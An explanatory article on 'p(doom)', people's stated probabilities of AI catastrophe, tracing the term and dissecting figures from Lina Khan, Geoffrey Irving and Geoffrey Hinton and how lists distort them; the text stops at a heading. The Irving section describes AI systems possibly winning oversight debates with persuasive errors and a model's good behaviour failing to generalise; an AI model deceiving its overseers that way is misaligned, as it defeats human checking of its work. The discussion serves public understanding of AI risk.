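# AI catastrophe probabilities stated by executives, pioneers and officials, and the lists that compile them

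## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe contains, and how the lists began

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(rain) stands for the chance of rain. "Doom" has no agreed meaning, and most speakers leave it undefined. Some mean the death of every human. Others include the collapse of civilisation, or an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future whether or not people die.

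Heads of AI companies, prizewinning computer scientists, government officials and podcast hosts have all given probabilities of AI catastrophe, and others have compiled them into tables, charts and ranked lists. A typical entry consists of a name and a percentage, perhaps with a date, and usually simplifies what the speaker had in mind.

### From a forum comment to the newspapers

Philosophers estimated the probability of human extinction before the term "p(doom)" existed. In Times Higher Education, John Leslie discussed the risk of "Doom Within Five Centuries", by which he meant human extinction. He first put it at about 5 percent, then raised his estimate to 40 percent after considering the "doomsday argument", which draws conclusions about humanity's future from a person's place in the order of all human births. Leslie's label included the time period, and he explained why he had changed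 his estimate, but later users of the term mostly left out both details.

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum of the "rationalist" community, whose members like to attach probabilities to their beliefs. The commenter, a sceptical programmer named Tim Tyler, was writing about prophecies of the end of the world in general, not AI in particular. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested that doom sells. One of his examples was the astronomer Martin Rees, to whom he attributed a probability of 0.5. Rees had actually written that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation on Earth" would survive the century. This put the probability of civilisation's collapse at 0.5 or more, and civilisation could collapse without humans dying out. Tyler's figure left out both the lower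 bound and the event definition, meaning the outcome to which the probability refers.

For the next fourteen years the term was shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers. Some of them credited it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known pessimist about AI. Yudkowsky disliked the term and proposed asking people instead what minimum policy they thought would prevent extinction.

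Wider attention came in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and senior researchers began to warn the public. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gave no probability. More than 300 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to *Mitigating the risk of AI should be a global priority* (Allyn, 2023), from the American broadcaster NPR. In July Australia's ABC News introduced p(doom) to general readers, saying it had started as "a dark in-joke".

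Kevin Roose's article "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric", which The New York Times published on 6 December 2023, did the most to spread the term. Roose traced the term to Tyler's comment and its new prominence to the months after GPT-4. He also noted the problem that speakers did not share a definition of doom, a time period or a set of assumptions. Critics, including Roose, have suggested that giving a number partly serves to signal that one belongs among the people who have thought seriously about the risk.

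On the day Roose's article appeared, Senator Chuck Schumer opened a closed forum on AI at the Capitol by asking everyone present for their p(doom). Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported that one participant called the moment "kind of surreal". The answers varied widely, some people declined to give one, and Schumer would not tell reporters his own. A day later, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained the term as a score out of 100, on which 80 makes a person a "doomer" and 5 means a 5 percent chance. The writer then gave a personal figure of "maybe 0.05". That is one chance in 2,000 on a scale out of 100, but 5 percent, a hundred times as much, as a probability between 0 and 1. The article does not make clear which the writer meant.

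Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023) also came out on 7 December. (The date is sometimes given as 12 July, probably because someone read 12/07 with the day first.) It explained the same scale from zero to 100 and reported the scores of several people in the industry, so it was already a compilation as well as an explainer.

The term reached many more people in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post got over 110 million views on X within days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

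### The parts of a complete estimate

A percentage means nothing until the event is defined, and Axios alone has defined p(doom) in several ways. In December 2023 it defined the term as the probability of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) being disastrous for humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined it as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. By September 2026 Axios was calling "doom" a catch-all for several paths, from people who use AI as a weapon to systems that escape control. If a terrorist used AI to design a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population, it might count as doom under the 2026 definition but clearly not under the 2025 one.

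*Taboo P(doom)*, a LessWrong post, separates extinction from disempowerment on the grounds that preventing them plausibly takes different measures and that a person's starting probability for each should be quite different. A reader of the post noticed that "the probability that we're doomed" can mean either the chance that the bad outcome happens or the chance that it is already inevitable.

An estimate also depends on its time horizon, the period within which the outcome must happen for the estimate to count as right. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) listed some of the things people might mean by the term, including that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. King added in a footnote that the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently means "ever". Fridman put his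 own p(doom) at about 10 percent in June 2025. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10 percent. The two estimates look similar in a table, but if King is right about Fridman, Hubinger assigns at least as much risk to ten years as Fridman does to the whole future.

King's last two readings are conditional estimates, which assume that something else happens first. People disagree about whether it is fair to ask for them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer a large survey of AI researchers partly because some questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that not every researcher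 accepts that assumption, and that almost any answer could then be used for an alarming headline. Conditional questions are legitimate, but their answers mislead when people repeat them without the condition.

A stated probability also depends on how the speaker expects people to respond to the danger, though speakers rarely say what they expect. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that the single figure makes the risk look like a constant of physics, when effective global regulation might lower it greatly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar objection in a footnote to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that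 if everybody mistakes the second view for the first, the numbers could help to bring about a disaster that people might have prevented.

An estimate also has a date, since people change their minds. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a figure above 80 percent in 2023 and said it had been about 20 percent two years earlier. The relevant date is the day the person gave the estimate, but lists sometimes show the day an editor opened the source, which can be years later.

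Last, a stated probability may or may not take other people's views into account. An independent impression is the probability a person reaches from their own reasoning alone, while an all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to the views of others. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put his independent impression at more than 50 percent and his estimate after adjusting for other people's opinions at 10 to 20 percent. Readers learn more about a speaker's reasoning from the independent impression, but the all-things-considered estimate is presumably the one to act on. The two do not mix well in a list. Averaging all-things-considered estimates also counts some opinions twice, because each speaker has already factored in the views of others.

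### One speaker, several percentages

Ana, an invented researcher, thinks there is a 60 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) by 2050, and a 90 percent chance that somebody eventually does. She thinks that superintelligence, whenever it comes, has a 50 percent chance of leading straight to an AI takeover, and that there is no risk of a takeover without it. If a takeover happens, she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that every human dies.

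Her probability of a takeover by 2050 is a sum over the two ways the world could go:

P(takeover) = P(takeover if built) × P(built) + P(takeover if not built) × P(not built)

= 0.5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.30

The second term is zero only because Ana thinks less capable systems have no chance of taking over. If she gave them a 5 percent chance of doing so by 2050, the total would rise to 32 percent.

Her 50 percent is a weighted average. She thinks the risk is 65 percent if companies race to build superintelligence and 20 percent if governments force them to go slowly, and she gives governments a one in three chance of doing so. Two thirds of 65 plus one third of 20 is 50. Finally, suppose that colleagues she respects put the chance of a takeover by 2050 at 10 percent, and that she gives their view the same weight as her own.

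| What Ana takes the question to mean | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, if companies race to superintelligence | stated directly | 65% |
| AI takeover, if somebody builds superintelligence | ⅔ × 65% + ⅓ × 20% | 50% |
| AI takeover, at any time | 0.5 × 0.9 | 45% |
| AI takeover by 2050 | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% |
| AI takeover by 2050, after weighing her colleagues' views | average of 30% and 10% | 20% |
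| Human extinction through AI takeover by 2050 | 0.3 × 0.4 | 12% |

All six are honest answers to "What's your p(doom)?", and Ana's views are the same in every row. A newspaper that printed 65 percent one year and 12 percent the next could wrongly report that she had become less worried.

Another researcher might be certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2050 but think it only 30 percent likely to end in a takeover. A list would show him and Ana both at 30 percent, even though they disagree about how soon the technology will come and how dangerous it is.

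### A degree of belief

A p(doom) figure expresses how strongly a person believes that AI will cause a catastrophe. It can't be measured the way an insurer measures the frequency of house fires, because there are no past cases to count. An AISafety.info explainer, *What is "p(doom)"?*, compares it with watching a match and thinking that one side has a 20 percent chance of winning. Someone who thinks this might bet at odds of four to one against that side even if the two teams had never met. Such numbers can change with whatever the person is thinking about that day, even without new information. The argument for using them anyway is that words are less precise. "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below 1 percent to one person and below 20 percent to another.

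Hinton told CNN, more bluntly, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess from gut feeling. His remarks appear in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 round-up that also lists his own estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

A single probability does not show what the estimate is based on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) uses a six-sided die to distinguish randomness from ignorance. A player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Based on the faces already seen, the player would estimate one in three. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, as with the die's unseen faces.

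Lohn would have experts divide their judgement into three parts that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will come, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has firm views and thinks catastrophe is unlikely. An expert who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows almost nothing. In both cases a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe (0.001 is a quarter of 0.004), so both could truthfully say "25 percent". Lohn recommends asking how strong the evidence is on each side, which is sensible for future interviews but does little to clarify figures people have already given.

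Readers outside the field tend to take a stated probability as a firmer estimate than insiders do. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the laboratory reading. They think people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "a bit like baseball cards", and that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting the field down. Their point holds even if the figures mostly reflect ignorance, because passengers would not be reassured to learn that nobody knows whether their plane will crash.

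### The compilations and what to ask of them

Several kinds of compilation collect these figures. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, ranks people by percentage in its *List of p(doom) values*. Wikipedia keeps a table of named estimates, and quotation pages such as Yudkowsky and Soares's print some of the speaker's own words. News outlets publish round-ups when the subject attracts attention, and researchers maintain databases of estimates.

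Every row in the lists goes back to an occasion, such as an interview, a post or a remark on a stage. To interpret the figure, a reader needs to know what the speaker was asked, which outcome they meant and by when, what they assumed would happen first, what day they said it, and whether they were giving their own impression or allowing for other people's. The reader also needs to follow the source chain, the sequence of pages through which the figure passed from the speaker to the list, because the wording can change at any link.

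## Lina Khan's 15 percent, and figures from other officials

Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, from June 2021 to January 2025. Lists of p(doom) figures give hers as 15 percent. She gave that figure in November 2023, at the end of an interview on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton.

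The hosts ended by asking Khan, as they had asked many guests, how likely it was that AI "will kill us all." Khan replied that she had to stay an optimist. When asked whether that meant zero, she said, "Maybe like 15%," and the hosts joked about it.

The question was clearly about everybody dying, but nobody mentioned a time period or any condition, such as somebody building superintelligence first. Khan had tried to answer without a number, and gave one only when the follow-up offered her zero. A person who thinks the risk is low but doesn't want to say zero has to pick some modest figure on the spot. Khan probably wouldn't have defended 15 percent against 5 or 25.

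Khan and the hosts spent very little of the interview on extinction. They mostly discussed competition, scams, copyright and open models, which are AI systems that anyone can download and run. The episode's description, in The New York Times' *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition* (2023), mentions how the FTC regulates AI and whether Khan's tactics against big technology companies were working, but not extinction.

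Khan's prepared remarks on AI at Stanford, eight days before the episode came out, had the same emphasis. Crawford (2023) reported in *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I* that Khan granted that much about the technology's future was uncertain, but warned that AI companies had no exemption from antitrust law.

### From the podcast to the lists

Roose repeated the 15 percent in his New York Times article on p(doom), less than four weeks after the episode, but did not include the exchange that had produced it. PauseAI and Wikipedia also omit the exchange. By August 2025 the figure had reached The Atlantic, where Wong (2025) wrote in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Khan "put hers at 15 percent", which sounds much more deliberate than "maybe like". Two days later the user Celerity copied the passage to the forum Democratic Underground.

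| Where the figure appears | Outcome | Date of Khan's statement | Khan's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Fork, November 2023 | AI "will kill us all" | 10 November 2023 (episode) | chair of the FTC |
| Wong, August 2025 | "an AI doomsday" | not given | "former head" |
| PauseAI, copy of May 2026 | "very bad outcomes", such as extinction | not given | "head of FTC" |
| Wikipedia, late 2026 | existential catastrophe, which varies by speaker | not given | "Former chair" |

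PauseAI's definition of doom includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population or a cyberattack that makes society collapse. Khan's 15 percent was for AI killing everybody, so her figure for PauseAI's broader outcome would be at least 15 percent. If she also saw a 10 percent chance of a disaster that left survivors, it would be 25 percent. She was never asked about such disasters, so her figure under PauseAI's definition is unknown.

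The lists also change the tone of what Khan said. A listener would have thought she was inclined to play down the danger, but PauseAI ranks her just below one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a one-in-six chance of death, and just above Elon Musk. Some entries in the ranking have a short note on what the person said or meant, but Khan's has none. Wikipedia's "c. 15%" keeps some of her hesitation.

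Both ways of describing Khan's job can mislead. PauseAI's May 2026 copy still described her as running the FTC, sixteen months after she left, so readers could mistake the figure for a serving regulator's current view. "Former chair" is accurate, and the economist Paul Krugman introduced her that way in a July 2026 interview, *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026). But next to an undated figure, it could suggest that she made the estimate after leaving office. "Chair of the FTC when she spoke, November 2023" would prevent both mistakes and make clear that the estimate is three years old, in a field where much has changed since.

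### Senator Schumer's question

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked about p(doom) at the Senate's eighth AI Insight Forum less than a month after Khan's interview. The forum was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The question became public only because people in the room told Axios about it. Schumer then confirmed to Axios that the topic had come up.

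Schumer's published opening and closing statements do not mention that anyone discussed probabilities. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he asked for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and said the goal was not to cause panic. He also asked the participants to avoid clumsy comparisons of AI with fire, electricity or nuclear power. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) lists points on which he thought everyone could agree, including that unchecked AI poses both immediate and long-term risks.

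Most of the people he asked were not officials. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) listed a director at the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Another was Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Participants could submit up to five pages beforehand. In his submission, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Bourgon argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. The computer scientist Andrew Ng also took part. His letter about the forum, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, describes a "rousing dialogue" and discusses the danger that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack.

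Their answers would have been hard to compare even if somebody had written them down. Schumer raised two dangers in one sentence of his opening statement: that people might use AI to create a deadly pathogen, and that AI might surpass the smartest humans. One participant could have been thinking of the pathogen and another of a loss of control.

Afterwards Schumer gave reporters his impression but no numbers. He told Axios that some participants he thought would worry about catastrophic risks were less alarmed than he had expected, and the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reports that he said the panel had taken a calmer approach. Without knowing the answers and what he had expected them to be, nobody outside the room can tell how large the difference was. For example, someone he expected to say 50 percent might have said 5.

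### Geoffrey Irving's 50 percent

Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In a TIME essay on 3 October, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems" at about 50 percent.

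Unlike Khan, he explained his estimate. He chose a figure close to 50 percent because several of the most basic debates about AI's future are unresolved, and he doesn't expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course. He did not claim the figure was precise, but he concluded that AI development should be paused now.

Irving wrote in the essay that what people do over a period of two to ten years will determine the outcome. He did not write that the deaths would happen within those years, though a compiler could easily mistake the period for a time horizon.

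Wikipedia's table dates his 50 percent to 15 October, the date of the X post it cites, although the TIME essay appeared twelve days earlier. According to a note, the figure applies if somebody creates artificial superintelligence, but the sentence in TIME does not include that condition.

Irving's 50 percent could be conditional on somebody building superintelligence, or it could be his overall estimate. If he thought there was an 80 percent chance of superintelligence being built, and that no lesser AI could kill everyone, the first reading would make his overall estimate 40 percent, and the second would make his conditional estimate 62.5 percent. The two estimates would be equal if he were sure that superintelligence is coming, and he may be close to that. Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, summarised him as expecting that it could arrive within two to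 three years. But Irving is also campaigning for a pause, which would make superintelligence less likely if it held, at least for a while, and so widen the gap between the two estimates.

Irving gave many of the reasons for his worry in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said the leading companies train a model to have a good character, use models to help supervise the training of stronger ones, and watch for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but he worries because all the evidence comes from systems below superintelligence, and he expects something like a phase shift when models pass human level. He recalled that a DeepMind model called Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things, but this good behaviour did not carry over to a new kind of task. When his team then trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

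His other main example comes from experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI with human debaters. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who had not seen the problem. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so long and complicated that neither debater could find its mistake. The honest one could only say that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that a real flaw could be pointed out. Irving worries that AI systems could win in the same way when people rely on them to check each other's work, so that training would reward persuasive errors. He said nobody has a good solution.

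These are good reasons to doubt that current methods will be enough, but they don't support 50 percent over 30 or 70. If the figure mostly stands for ignorance, it also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing and gives "we die" and "we survive" equal weight gets 50 percent, but would get 33 after splitting survival into "people keep superintelligence under control" and "nobody builds it" and weighing all three equally. Irving could accept this and keep his conclusion, since the case for a pause would hardly be weaker at 33 percent.

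Geoffrey Irving was no longer an official when he published the figure. He still had his government job when The Cognitive Revolution released *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* on 1 March 2026. By 29 June, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview, he had cofounded Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. When the host said that he had been advising the government, Irving corrected him: "I was part of the government." TIME correctly described him as a former chief scientist and ran the essay as opinion.

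### Whether the office adds anything

Khan's 15 percent was her own estimate, not the FTC's. The commission's members decide by majority vote, and their work does not include forecasting human extinction. When Khan told the Stanford audience that AI companies had no exemption from antitrust law, she was describing what her agency could do. She could not speak with the same authority about extinction, and her view deserves about as much weight as that of any other well-informed person who had not studied the question.

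Khan did not suggest that her 15 percent estimate drew on confidential information, and the way she gave it makes that unlikely. Regulators may have information that outsiders lack, because they can demand internal documents and talk directly to company heads. An estimate based on that access would deserve attention even if the official gave it casually.

Khan's answer is better evidence of attitudes in Washington than of the risk from AI. In late 2023 the head of a federal agency could understand the question and answer with a number well above zero, apparently without finding it absurd. Wong used the figure in roughly this way, to illustrate that asking people for their p(doom) had become almost common even outside Silicon Valley. PauseAI's ranking lists it as one estimate of the risk among others, where her title makes the number look more authoritative than it is.

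Irving's work, by contrast, bears directly on the question, and his estimate would be worth reading even if he had never worked for a government. His former post is evidence of what he knows, but it does not make his 50 percent estimate a British government figure. Paul Christiano's entry in PauseAI's list has a similar problem, because it gives his later title at the US AI Safety Institute beside an estimate he gave before he joined.

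Serving officials can respond to the danger without giving a percentage. In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for artificial intelligence, answered warnings of an extinction-level event by calling on countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, Fortune). A minister who put the chance of extinction at 15 percent would have to explain why the government was not doing much more about it. Schumer may have kept his own number private to avoid the same difficulty, though he gave no reason.

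## Geoffrey Hinton: one speaker, several numbers

Geoffrey Hinton has been answering questions about the probability of an AI catastrophe since 2023, and his answers range from no number to more than 50 percent. He has changed his mind about some things in that time, mainly how soon the danger could come, but many of the differences arise because his answers were about different outcomes or periods.

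Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems. He left Google in 2023, partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. Headline writers often call him the "godfather of AI". He recalled in an interview for BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) that Andrew Ng gave him the name at a meeting where Hinton kept interrupting everybody, and said he didn't think Ng meant it as a compliment.

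| Date and occasion | How the number came up | Answer | Outcome and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | asked about the chance of AI "wiping out humanity" | "not inconceivable" | human extinction, no period |
| Late 2023 | Kevin Roose reported it in The New York Times | 10% | human extinction within 30 years, without strong regulation |
| 2024, BBC | in an interview | even odds | AI tries to take control, in 5 to 20 years |
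| 14 June 2024, BNN Bloomberg | in an interview | "50-50" | AI "outsmarts humanity" |
| 27 June 2024, METR video | in a question session | above 50% (his own view); 10–20% (allowing for other people's) | "the existential threat", no period |
| December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | asked whether he had changed his one-in-ten estimate | "Not really, 10% to 20%" | human extinction within 30 years |
| April 2025, CBS | in an interview | 10–20% | AI "will take over", no period |
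| July 2025, on stage with Nicholas Thompson | asked whether 20% in 20 years was correct | "More or less, yes" | "something catastrophic", within 20 years |
| 9 September 2026, BBC Newsnight | asked about another researcher's figure of over 10% | 10% is "not unreasonable" | everyone killed, within 10 years |

People also quote Hinton as putting the odds of good outcomes at "kinda 50-50". It is unclear when he said this or what question he was answering.

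### The first 10 percent

The 10 percent that Roose reported was conditional on governments not regulating AI strongly. Hinton's overall estimate would have been lower if he thought they might. For example, if he had given strong regulation an even chance and thought it would cut the risk to 2 percent, his overall estimate would have been 6 percent.

A 2023 list from the website Secure AI Future gives Hinton's estimate as 10 percent but omits the condition and the 30-year timeframe. *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*, which gives the references for a campaign video's script, reproduces that list.

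### Even odds, but of what?

Hinton gave several answers of around 50 percent in 2024, not all about the same thing. BNN Bloomberg reported a "50-50 chance" that AI "outsmarts humanity". This could mean that AI becomes more intelligent than people, which would not necessarily hurt anybody, or that it defeats them.

In the BBC interview, Hinton gave a 50 percent chance that AI would try to take control of humanity in the next five to twenty years, according to a Japanese blog post, *Geoffrey Hinton : 大多数の AI 専門家は AI が人間の知性を超えると予想している* (2024). Such an attempt could fail. If he thought it had a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of a takeover would be 15 percent, in the middle of the 10 to 20 percent he usually gives. A list that recorded the 50 percent as his p(doom) would then overstate his estimate more than threefold.

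In the METR session, however, Hinton explained his usual figure in terms of other people's opinions.

### The METR answer and its missing half

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, published a recording of a question session with Hinton on 27 June 2024. About 38 minutes in, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent, but that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He gave 10 to 20 percent as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". He added that people had a good chance of surviving but needed to think very hard about how.

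He didn't describe how he combined the opinions, but a weighted average gives a rough idea of how far he defers to others. His own figure is above 50 percent. Even if everybody else he knows put the risk at zero, his own view could count for no more than 40 percent of the total, or the result would come out above 20. It would count for much less if his acquaintances were moderately worried. Suppose that his own figure is 55 percent and theirs average 10. To end up at 15, he has to give his own view a weight of one ninth:

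1/9 × 55% + 8/9 × 10% = 15%

This is a lot of deference from someone who helped to invent the technology. It is easier to defend for AI risk than for most subjects, since nobody has a record of successful predictions about human extinction, and Hinton has no particular reason to trust his intuition over that of other well-informed people. But he can also say why he thinks some of the optimists are wrong. In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him on stage about the arguments of Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun holds that current AI is too limited to be very dangerous because it can't plan and has no model of the world. Hinton replied that AI was improving in all those respects. If he is confident of that, it is hard to see why LeCun's low estimate should lower his own very much, though the best reason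 is probably that he has been confident and wrong before.

The meaning of "the existential threat" is less clear, but Hinton seems to be referring to an AI takeover. According to MIT Sloan's report of a 2023 talk, he used the phrase just after warning that it would be bad for everyone "if we allow it to take over". People might survive a takeover, so his probability of extinction could be lower than either of the METR figures.

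Wikipedia's editors included both numbers from Hinton's answer. Their row for him reads "10-20% (all-things-considered); >50% (independent impression)", with the date of the recording and a link to the relevant moment. A reader who knows the terms in parentheses can work out nearly everything Hinton said.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, the quotation page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes only the first half of Hinton's sentence: "I actually think the risk [of the existential threat] is more than 50 percent." The page puts a full stop there, although Hinton went on with a "but". An introductory line describes Hinton as "speaking on his personal estimates". A very careful reader might guess from "personal" that he has another kind of estimate too, but nothing on the page confirms it.

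The people who made the page evidently knew the recording well, since one of their notes corrects Hinton's statement "earlier in the video" that Yudkowsky was 99.999 percent confident of disaster. They may have thought the first half was the part worth printing, because the page is about what leading scientists believe and Hinton had just admitted that he usually keeps his own belief to himself. A reader who had seen only "10 to 20 percent" would learn something true and important from the quotation.

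Even so, the shortened version is misleading, because Hinton gave a lower range of 10 to 20 percent in the same answer. He called it more plausible, and it is the one he has repeated in public since. Quoting one more sentence would have fixed the problem without weakening the page much, since 10 to 20 percent is still an alarming estimate from a Nobel laureate who has taken the optimists' views into account.

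The references for the campaign video have the same gap. They quote only the "more than 50%", from a clip posted on X three days after METR's recording came out. The Secure AI Future list, which puts Hinton at 10 percent, appears further down. The document also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying, in 2024, that Hinton "believes that we maybe have 4 years left". This is second-hand, and it is unclear whether Russell meant four years until extinction or until AI overtakes people. The document therefore gives three quite different versions of Hinton's view without explaining how they fit together.

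### "Not really" and "If anything"

The best-known report of a change in Hinton's estimate comes from a short exchange in December 2024 on Today, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme. Today hands some editions to guest editors over Christmas. One of that year's guest editors was Sajid Javid, a former chancellor of the exchequer, who chose AI as his main theme, according to BBC Radio 4's *Bonus*, a podcast episode about his edition.

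When asked whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse, Hinton said, "Not really, 10% to 20%." Javid told him that his estimate was going up. "If anything," Hinton replied, adding that people had never before had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

The Guardian reported this on 27 December under the headline that the "godfather of AI" had shortened the odds of the technology wiping out humanity over the next 30 years. A move from a 10 percent chance towards 20 percent does shorten the odds, from nine to one against towards four to one against.

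There is a good case for the headline. Hinton's 2023 figure was 10 percent, and his new range was 10 to 20 percent. When Javid pointed out the increase, Hinton didn't object, and he gave a reason to be worried. He also said that the technology was developing "much faster" than he had expected, which fits with a higher estimate. The 2023 figure had assumed weak regulation, which nobody mentioned on the radio. If the new range was Hinton's overall estimate, his estimate under weak regulation must have been at least as high, so the real increase since 2023 may have been larger than the headline implied.

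But his first words were "Not really". "If anything" usually means that any change is in the direction the other person suggests, and doesn't mean that the speaker has revised a figure. Hinton had already given METR the same range of 10 to 20 percent in June, and it looked new in December only because people compared it with the 10 percent from 2023.

The headline was right that Hinton's number had risen, but it made a casual answer sound like a decision. He may well have become more worried between 2023 and 2024. If so, he thought the difference too small to merit more than "not really", probably because he regards all these numbers as guesses. Someone who is guessing can say 10 percent one day and 10 to 20 percent the next without having learned anything new.

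Readers of the full Guardian report could judge this for themselves because it included the exchange. The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* has the same headline, but people who have used up their free articles see only the opening lines, which leave out "Not really". Those lines compare his earlier 10 percent chance of "a catastrophic outcome for humanity" with his new 10 to 20 percent chance of "human extinction". A catastrophe need not kill everybody, so if both descriptions were exact, his estimate of the chance of extinction would have risen by more than the difference between the two figures.

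Other outlets made the change sound more definite. Macao News (2024) reported that Hinton had "upped his previous prediction" of 10 percent to as much as 20, and LADbible wrote that he "admitted that the risk had increased". An anonymous blog post, *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024), did quote "Not really", despite its title.

### How 10 to 20 became 20

Hinton kept to his range in the first half of 2025. According to TechSpot, he told CBS in April that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems "will take over", adding that he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk and that the figure was "just a wild guess". At the end of May, the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ also gave his figure as 10 to 20 percent in *Geoffrey Hinton*, its summary of an interview.

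Less than three weeks later, the description of a podcast episode, The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), said the episode would explain why there was "a real 20% chance" of human extinction. The description omitted the lower end of Hinton's range and called the chance "real", although he had called the number a wild guess in the spring.

Thompson also used the top of the range when he questioned Hinton in July 2025. He said that, judging by Hinton's public comments, he believed Hinton had put the risk of "something catastrophic happening to humanity" at about 20 percent in the next 20 years, and asked if that was correct (transcript in Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). "More or less, yes," Hinton said, adding that all such numbers were just gut feelings and that there was no really good way to estimate any of them.

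Thompson supplied both the percentage and the period, and Hinton replied "more or less". Agreeing to someone else's number is weaker evidence than offering one, since people tend to let a figure pass if it is roughly right. Hinton would probably have given the same answer to 15 percent in 25 years. In its summary above the transcript, Digital Watch describes him as "estimating a 20% chance of catastrophic harm" without mentioning that the number came from the interviewer, although a longer report on the same page quotes the remark about gut feelings.

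The outcome Hinton was estimating also changed during the conversation. He had compared today's AI to a cute tiger cub that might turn dangerous when it grows up. Thompson asked how the cub would devour everyone in the room, and then whether it would devour 20 percent of them. They settled on a 20 percent chance that it devours everybody, rather than a certainty that it devours a fifth of the audience. This cleared up the ambiguity, but it also changed the outcome from "something catastrophic", which could leave billions of survivors, to the death of every human. Hinton kept the same percentage for both. Either he thinks any AI catastrophe would kill everybody, or the number isn't precise enough for the difference to matter to him.

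### The same 10 percent over a shorter period

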